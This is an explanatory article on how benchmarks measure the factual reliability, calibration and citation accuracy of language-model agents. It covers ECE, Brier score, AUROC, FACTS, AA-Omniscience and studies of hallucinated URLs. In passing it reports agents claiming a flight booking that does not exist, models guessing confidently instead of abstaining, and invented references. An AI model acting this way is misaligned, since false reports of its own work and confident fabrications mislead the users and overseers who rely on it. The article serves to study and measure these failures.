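# Benchmarks for the Reliability of Language-Model Agents and Their Use in Calibrating Confidence Before Deployment

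## Confidence, correctness and calibration

An agent is a language model that completes a task in steps, calling tools such as web search or code. Much of the work people give to agents ends in a factual answer, such as a figure, a legal rule, or a summary of evidence with links. Researchers measure how reliable these answers are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark score is an average over those tasks, but after deployment a user has to judge a single answer. The agent's stated confidence can help the user do this if tests have shown how often, for example, its "90% sure" answers are right.

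Suppose a nurse asks an agent for the dose of an antibiotic for a child. The agent runs a search, opens a few pages and returns a dose in milligrams, a link to a guideline and the words "90% sure". Nobody on the ward has an answer key, and the dose may be wrong. The linked guideline may give a different dose, may have changed recently or may not exist. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists incorrect drug dosages among the frequent failures of language models in medical question answering, and adds that non-experts cannot easily detect them. The nurse still has to decide whether to give the dose, look it up elsewhere or call the pharmacist.

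### What a benchmark records

The answer on the nurse's screen is the end of a trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide also says that a test of an agent always covers the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it requests and carries out its tool calls. A model's score with one harness may therefore not hold with another.

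Scoring needs ground truth, the answer or outcome that the evaluator treats as correct. For the antibiotic, it might be the dose in the current national formulary. A simple program that compares text will mark "0.5 g four times a day" wrong if the answer key has "500 mg every six hours". Many benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Judges also make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union.

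The measures in this section require the grader to score each answer as 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong). This is easy for a multiple-choice question but harder for a paragraph. For example, if an answer about a drug gives the right dose but the wrong interval between doses, someone has to decide whether to count it as correct.

The second thing to record is confidence. Stated confidence is the probability that a model gives, when asked, of its own answer being right. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had models follow each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked the agent to rate its own confidence after it had completed the task. The rating is generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request. When Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement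 Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked the same small models for confidence in three formats, the scores barely correlated. Evaluators should therefore keep the exact prompt with the result.

Other signals can stand in for stated confidence:

- Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer as it produces them.
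- Agreement between repeated samples is the share of several attempts at the same question that arrive at the same answer.

The measures below work for any of these signals, once the signal is expressed as a number between 0 and 1. They assess confidence in the finished answer. Confidence over the many steps of a long task raises other difficulties.

### Calibration and the measures of it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the formal definition that work on language models still uses. Confidence is calibrated if, for every value p,

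P(correct | confidence = p) = p

where the upright bar means "given that". Of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the agent is overconfident at that level; if 95 are, it is underconfident. The definition concerns groups of answers and leaves open which 20 of the 100 are the bad ones. It is also separate from accuracy, the plain share of answers that are correct: an agent that is right 30% of the time and always gives 0.3 satisfies it perfectly.

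No finite test can check the definition exactly, because confidence can take any value from 0 to 1 and few answers may share any one of them. Evaluators therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

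Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the number of all answers. Zero is the best possible value.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has probability q of being right and the agent reports confidence c, the expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which simplifies to (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on c, so the expected score is lowest only when c equals q. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which ECE is not.

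AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Scores that rank answers no better than a coin flip give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged but may make calibration much worse.

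### A hundred answers, worked through

A hypothetical agent answers 100 benchmark questions. It gives 60 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 42 are correct, and 40 with 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are correct. Its accuracy is 66%.

The agent is calibrated at 0.6 confidence, where 24 of 40 answers are correct, but overconfident at 0.9, where 42 of 60 (0.7) are correct. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, which makes 15.0 over the 60 answers. The 40 answers at 0.6 add 9.6, so the score is 24.6 / 100 = 0.246.

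Now replace every 0.9 by 0.7. This is a very small calibration map, meaning a function fitted on labelled data that turns a raw confidence score into a corrected probability. The ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.222. AUROC does not move, because 0.7 is still above 0.6. It was poor to begin with. There are 66 × 34 = 2,244 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and the lower in 432; the other 1,140 are ties. With a tie counted as half a win, AUROC is 0.55. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, and would yield 0.30 here. Agents that favour a few round numbers produce many ties, so the convention matters.)

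An agent can also reach an ECE of 0 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.66, its overall accuracy. All 100 answers then fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, but confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as the reason to report AUROC alongside ECE, and *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls it "bucket collapse". Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version in practice, where stated confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the overall accuracy, but separated right from wrong answers poorly.

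The table adds another agent for comparison. This agent is also right 66 times in 100, with 54 of 60 answers correct at 0.9 confidence and 12 of 40 correct at 0.3.

| Confidence scores | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as first given | 66% | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.6, after correction | 66% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 66% | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
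| 0.9 and 0.3, the comparison agent | 66% | 0 | 0.138 | 0.82 |

The corrected scores barely beat the constant on the Brier score, 0.222 against 0.224. Murphy's 1973 decomposition, published for weather forecasts, explains why. It splits the Brier score into a miscalibration term, minus a term for how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones (the "resolution"), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the original scores, that is 0.024 − 0.0024 + 0.2244. The correction reduces the miscalibration term to zero. But the resolution is only 0.0024, because answers at the higher confidence are right 70% of the time and the rest 60%, and changing the confidence assigned to each group doesn't change how often its answers are right. The comparison agent has a resolution of 0.0864.

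### How grouping changes the ECE

In the example, each confidence value had its own bin, but binning the same answers differently can change the ECE. If 36 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been correct instead of 24, the agent would have been overconfident by 0.2 on 60 answers and underconfident by 0.3 on the other 40. With separate bins, the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.78, so the ECE would be 0.

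Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but add noise. If a bin holds ten answers, each given with 0.7 confidence, even a perfectly calibrated agent will show an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy by chance. The introductory survey *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias, which grows with fewer bins, and variance, which grows with more. Experiments in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that minimizes bias rises with the number of answers, so no fixed number suits every evaluation.

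Stated confidence makes expected calibration error (ECE) more sensitive to binning, because models mostly repeat a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Most equal-width bins are therefore empty, and moving a boundary slightly can shift a large block of answers into another bin. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of the same answers with equal-width bins and with bins holding equal numbers of answers, and the results differed by as much as 0.037. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning rule and sample size, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between agents that different teams tested may not reflect a difference in calibration.

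### What a deployer needs from the numbers

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the purpose of an agent's confidence is to let users decide whether to "act, verify, or defer". Acting on a wrong answer can do harm, while holding back on a correct one loses its benefit. In one prompt, Ghosh and colleagues offered the model 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A deployer can use the same scoring to choose which answers to act on. If p is the chance that an answer is right, acting on it has a positive expected score when p − 2(1 − p) is above 0, that is, when p is above two thirds.

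With the corrected confidence scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the deployer acts on the 60 answers scored 0.7 and gets 42 − 36 = 6 points. With a constant score of 0.66, no answer meets the threshold for acting, so the deployer gets 0 points. With the comparison agent, the deployer gets 54 − 12 = 42 points from its 60 confident answers. All three sets of confidence scores have an ECE of 0, so the differences in points come from ranking alone.

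If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 4 points, which is still mild for a drug dose, the confidence needed to act rises to 0.8. A deployer who believes the uncorrected 0.9 acts on 60 answers and loses 30 points, while one who has the corrected 0.7 holds them all back and loses nothing. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the difference in losses comes from calibration. But holding back every answer means the agent has done no useful work, and adjusting its confidence will not change that. To get useful work from the agent, the deployer needs more correct answers, or at least a group of answers that is right more than 80% of the time.

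Even a calibrated confidence score doesn't show why the agent is uncertain. The agent's confidence in the antibiotic dose may be 0.6 because the nurse did not give the child's weight, or because the search found no current guideline. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous, and for more retrieval or handing the matter to someone else when knowledge is missing.

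Deployers can seldom get calibration figures from the developer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration in any report. Measuring calibration would take little extra work for tasks with a clear right answer, because most benchmarks already mark each answer as correct or wrong and the evaluator would only have to collect a confidence score as well.

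## What benchmarks of factual reliability measure

Most benchmarks of factual reliability test one of three abilities: recalling facts from training, finding them by search, or staying faithful to a given document, which researchers call grounding. An agent that tells a nurse the dose of an antibiotic, for example, may have recalled the number, searched for it, or read it in a guideline the nurse attached, and a correct answer is evidence of a different ability in each case.

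### Recall, search and grounding in the FACTS suite

FACTS, which Google DeepMind released with the data-science platform Kaggle in December 2025, tests the same models on all three abilities and adds a test with images. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

- FACTS Parametric tests recall. Models answer 2,104 short questions without tools, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. The team kept only questions that five models with downloadable weights had all failed.
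- FACTS Search has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine. Most questions need several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers without naming them.
- FACTS Grounding supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from the document alone. Two model judges look for claims that the document does not support. A response that evades the request counts as wrong, however faithful it is.
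- FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions on images. A correct response must cover the essential facts on a human-written list and contradict nothing on it.

The table gives the accuracy of six of the 15 models at launch, in percent.

| Model | Recall | Search | Grounding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
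| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 |

OpenAI's o3 came fourth of the 15 models in both recall and search but fourteenth in grounding. GPT-5 mini got 16% of the recall questions right, about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, yet it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions. A newer model can also improve in one ability and get worse in another. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35% fewer on the recall questions, but its grounding score was 5 points lower, a gap larger than the margins of error.

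Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across the 15 models, it is 0.28 between recall and grounding, 0.23 between recall and search, and 0.04 between search and grounding. However, the team used Gemini models to pick hard search questions, for example by dropping every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This may have lowered the search scores of the two Gemini 2.5 models. Without them, the correlation of search with grounding rises to 0.54 and with recall to 0.47, while the correlation between recall and grounding falls to 0.18. The abilities may well be related, but even 0.54 leaves most of the differences in rank unexplained. A deployer whose agent will mainly read contracts therefore learns little from a recall score.

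In March 2026, different models still led on the overall average and on the image questions. According to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows benchmark results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average over the four parts, 67.7%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% at launch. The newsletter ranked the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 21 models on the image questions, with 46.9%.

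A model can also score high on grounding while giving false answers. If the nurse attaches a guideline with a misprinted dose, an answer that repeats the misprint will pass the grounding test, while one that silently corrects it may fail. The judges make mistakes too. The two that Cheng and colleagues chose agreed with human raters on 76% and 72% of 320 test responses.

Other benchmarks test only recall. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions, to correct wrong labels and remove repeated questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5%. The two models ranked in the same order on the FACTS recall questions.

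### AA-Omniscience

The main score in FACTS is accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, though the difference would matter to the nurse. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a recall benchmark that scores the two differently.

The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place.

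The model gets no tools or documents. Its instructions are to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model judge then compares the response with the answer key and gives it one of four grades. If the key has 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The fourth grade, not attempted, is for a response that admits to not knowing, even if it adds a guess. One example in the judge's instructions is a response that admits to not knowing who proposed a thought experiment but gives two possible names. It counts as not attempted even though one of the names is right.

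Let c be the number of correct answers, s the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions not attempted. The benchmark has three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + s + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + s + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (s + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it never answers. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. A model with 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions therefore has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only one in nine of its answers is wrong.

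At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%) but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which puts its net score at about −10.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October 2026, which removes questions that had become too easy or were already public and corrects faulty ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and GPT-5.6 Luna has replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, though models scored on average only 2 points lower on the new one.

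Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard now has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of its responses are wrong. Another 9% or so are abstentions or partly correct. Of the 21% that it did not get right, it therefore gave a wrong answer to 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true value could lie anywhere between 51% and 63%.)

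The table lists this result alongside others, including those for two models from October in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
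| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |

The best net score rose by about 62 points in a year, and nearly all of the rise comes from answering more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2 both gave wrong answers to about half of the questions they did not get right, a share called the hallucination rate. With the older model's rate, Fable's net score would be 69 instead of 67. The questions Fable still misses are probably harder, so the two rates aren't quite comparable. Even so, the higher score is no evidence that the newer model is better at recognising which questions it can't answer correctly.

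Gemini 4 Carbon reached its score differently. It answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 but declines to answer far more often when it would be wrong. Excluding partly correct answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers are right, compared with 87% for Fable and 79% for Opus 5.5. This share matters more than accuracy to someone who sees a single answer and cannot check it.

A low hallucination rate is of little use alone. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard at 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then learns the answers to three of those nine, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/18 (67%). Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination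 rate a weight of 5%, so the three extra correct answers would lower the model's index by about 0.2 points. The net score would rise from 67 to 70, as it should.

Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Anyone can therefore estimate a model's overall score from the public questions. But the company had adjusted the public sample so that the two sets would agree, and it published the sample only with the new version, before developers had time to train models on it. The close match is useful mainly as a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably been trained on the public ones.

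### When an answer is worth giving

The net score takes away one point for an error. The rule used earlier for deciding when to act on an answer extends to any penalty of k points. Answering pays if p − k(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, is above 0, that is, when

p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of k = 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, k = 4 gives 0.8, and k = 9 gives 0.9.

AA-Omniscience therefore tests only whether a model can tell if its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that is 55% sure should answer, as should one that is 99% sure, and the benchmark scores their answers the same way. When the answer is a drug dose, a nurse mainly needs to know which of the two it is. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might reduce the penalty to half a point. That would lower the threshold to one third, even further from what most professional uses require.

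Changing the penalty can also reverse the ranking of models. With k = 2, Claude Fable 5.2 would get 79 − 24 = 55 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 49. With k = 4, Fable would drop to 31 and Carbon only to about 40. The ranking reverses when k is a little under 3. A deployer who wants to act only on answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, which corresponds to k = 4, should therefore prefer Carbon, other things being equal.

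This calculation assumes that both models would abstain just as often under a different penalty, which might not be true. The instructions don't specify the size of the penalty, only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 80% sure follows that instruction, yet it loses points relative to a model that answers when it is 51% sure. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how cautiously they interpret the instruction.

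### Why models guess

With k = 0, the score is plain accuracy and the threshold is 0, so any guess beats an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that this is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, and developers, who want high scores, will train and select for guessing. On this view, adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the other benchmarks still reward guessing. The mainstream benchmarks would have to penalise errors and state the penalty in advance. For a model to answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t), the threshold formula solved for k.

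Results on the FACTS recall test illustrate the incentive to guess. OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% of the questions, got 57.0% right and got about 41% wrong. GPT-5 declined 13.3%, got 55.7% right and got about 31% wrong. By accuracy, o3 is slightly ahead, but with a one-point penalty for each error, its net score would be about 16 and GPT-5's about 25. Any penalty above roughly 0.13 points would put GPT-5 ahead. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under standard accuracy, but the FACTS score still averages accuracy.

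Better scoring may not solve the problem. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told to abstain when they don't know and lose points for errors, yet several of the strongest still answer wrongly about half the time when they lack the answer. Kalai and colleagues could reply that training on other benchmarks has already made guessing a habit. But these models may often be unable to tell a false memory from a true one, in which case no penalty would make them abstain at the right moments. The results don't show which explanation is correct, though Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of such errors suggests that developers can get models to abstain a good deal.

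Penalties for wrong answers can also reward excessive abstention. On the original AA-Omniscience, a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of 36. No model did this, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, but a developer who trained for the net score could easily have outranked most competitors with a useless model. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the FACTS recall questions and was right on only 37% of the rest, so frequent abstention does not guarantee that the remaining answers are accurate.

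An agent can usually do something better than abstain. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the FACTS recall questions. On the search questions, where it could look things up, it declined 23% and got 68% right. The two sets of questions differ, so the improvement is not all due to search, but an agent that recognises a gap in its memory can at least decide to search, and a benchmark without tools gives no credit for that decision.

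The harder objection, to my mind the decisive one for deployment, is about the penalty itself.

No single value of k suits a pub quiz, a legal memo and a question about a child's antibiotic, so a benchmark that fixes k measures behaviour for only one kind of use. If the model outputs a probability instead, each deployer can set a threshold based on how serious an error would be.

### Benchmarks that ask for a stated confidence

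Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Under its official prompt, the model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence score expressed as a probability. Agents also report their confidence on BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark for web browsing, where the score has to account for the agent's search as well as its memory.

Artificial Analysis uses the official prompt for HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from the exam, but its score counts only correct answers. In the October 27, 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. A day later, Artificial Analysis ranked the new Gemini 4 Carbon first. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 got 58% and Astra 50%.

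These accuracies affect any calibration error measured on the exam. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is 0.80 at 10% accuracy and 0.22 at 68%. The error falls by almost three quarters, even though the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A very high calibration error on a new, difficult benchmark is therefore partly due to the difficulty, and a later drop is partly due to models answering more questions correctly.

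An average over the whole exam can also hide differences between its halves. If Opus 5.5 gave a confidence of 0.9 on every question, it would be overconfident by 0.12 on the reasoning questions and by 0.32 on the knowledge questions. A deployer whose agent looks up facts would want the second figure and the AUROC.

Some newer tests record whether the model declines to answer instead of recording a probability. For example, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. This is easier to score, but again it shows only whether the model was confident enough to answer.

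### False statements in finished work

Agents often deliver a memo or a spreadsheet instead of a short answer, and a grader who checks the work against a checklist may miss false statements. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, the judge sees the task, the response and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. An invented figure that no criterion covers does not lower the model's score. In AA-Briefcase, where agents work through simulated business projects, the checklist judges also don't see the source files.

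Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 closes this gap for legal work. Artificial Analysis built it with the legal AI company Harvey from 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Three model judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the evaluation also checks it against the task's source documents. A memo that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

This rule is much stricter than a penalty of one point for each error, and it becomes stricter as the work gets longer. If a memo makes 40 material statements and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the memo has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. At 95% per statement, that falls to 13%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual chances of an error-free memo would be somewhat higher. Even so, an agent with an excellent record on single questions can still fail many such tasks, so its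 confidence in the whole memo should be well below its confidence in any one statement.

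## What benchmarks of citation reliability measure

Agents that search the web usually attach links to their statements, so that a reader can check a memo's 40 claims one by one. This helps only if the links are good. A citation here means a statement together with the link that the agent gives for it. Five questions decide whether it is a good one:

1. Does the source exist, or did it ever exist?
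2. Can a reader open it?
3. Is it relevant, meaning about the same subject as the statement?
4. Does it support the exact statement?
5. Is the source itself trustworthy?

Suppose an agent tells the nurse that a three-year-old should take 250 mg of the antibiotic three times a day. The table shows ratings for five links the agent might attach to that sentence.

| Link | Exists | Opens | Relevant | Supports | Trustworthy |
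|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented address on the national formulary's site | no | no | – | – | – |
| A hospital guideline with this dose, now offline | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The formulary's page on the antibiotic's side effects | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A forum post in which a parent gives this dose | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The formulary's dosing page, with this dose | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

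A program can easily answer the first two questions. The next two require someone to read the page, and the last requires knowledge from outside the page.

### Links that do not open

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses (URLs) from AI systems with a program. They use three definitions:

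- A non-resolving URL returns an error or fails to connect.
- A stale URL is a non-resolving one with at least one saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The page once existed.
- A hallucinated URL is a non-resolving one with no saved copy. It probably never existed.

The program ignores one error, code 403 ("forbidden"), because publishers' sites often send it to automated visitors.

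The first set of URLs comes from reports that AI systems wrote for the 100 research tasks in Du, Xu and colleagues' *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). Rao and colleagues analysed two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and eight search-augmented models, which answer using a search tool. The study reports 53,090 URLs in this set, but the counts for these ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems that the team left out of the analysis. The second set has 168,021 URLs from three newer models, which answered questions written by experts in 32 fields.

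The table gives the results for the first set, in percent of each system's URLs.

| System | URLs | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
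| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

The systems hallucinated between 3% and 13% of their URLs. The pooled rate is 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models, but the gap comes from one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied 73% of the deep research URLs. OpenAI Deep Research had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search-augmented models, including all four of OpenAI's own. How an agent handles links therefore seems to matter more than whether it does deep research. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Gemini's may combine the addresses of several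 pages into one that doesn't exist, but they could not check either explanation from outside the systems.

The number of links in a report matters to a reader, as does the share that are hallucinated. Gemini's agent gave 113 URLs per report, about 15 of them hallucinated, while OpenAI's gave 41, with one or two hallucinated.

### Differences between fields

For the second set, the study reports how many URLs did not open, again in percent.

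| Field | All three models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8 | 17.4 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Psychology | 10.2 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Business | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| All 32 fields | 8.2 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varies most across fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. GPT-5.1's rate in medicine is below its own average, although Rao and colleagues call the field consistently problematic across the three models. A hospital deploying a model would need that model's own figure for medicine, since the ranking of fields differs between models.

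These rates also describe search results more than citations. The team took the URLs from the source lists that the search tools returned with each answer, and an answer may cite only a few of the pages listed. GPT-5.1's lists averaged 46 URLs per question, and 18% of its URLs were from Reddit. Because Reddit limits rapid automated checks, the team counted all Reddit URLs as live after spot checks. Excluding them raises GPT-5.1's overall rate from 8.5% to 10.4%.

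### What a missing archive copy shows

The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, so if one of those pages goes offline, this method counts its address as hallucinated. The method can also miss invented addresses, because an invented address may happen to match a page that once existed, and some sites show a working page for any address.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out unclear cases such as 403 errors. But when they opened 600 unclear links in a real browser, 89% led to working sites, as did 99.7% of those with a 403 error. Leaving out such links therefore excludes few fabrications and cannot offset the overcount from real pages that the archive missed. The rates are safer to read as estimates that may be too high or too low.

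Later results from the same method suggest that it does mislabel real pages as hallucinated. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied it to 613 people's donated chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to controlled tests of newer models. Only 1–2% of the cited URLs counted as hallucinated, including some that the search engine had returned. Most pages in a search engine's results exist or did until recently, so at least part of that 1–2% is probably link rot.

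### Newer systems

The systems in the first table date from 2025, and newer ones do better on links. Amani and colleagues' figure of 1–2% comes from models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in ordinary chats that averaged one to eight links per answer, an easier task than a long report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial models on research tasks and found that 94–100% of their links opened, counting paywalls and blocked pages as failures. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, the recent high scorers on AA-Omniscience.

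The improvement seems to depend on having a search tool. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested models without internet access and compared newer and older versions from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. The newer models cited far more and, in every pair, fabricated more references per response. This may be because training with search tools rewards citing, and models keep citing when the tool is missing. If an agent sometimes loses its connection, its deployer should also test it without one.

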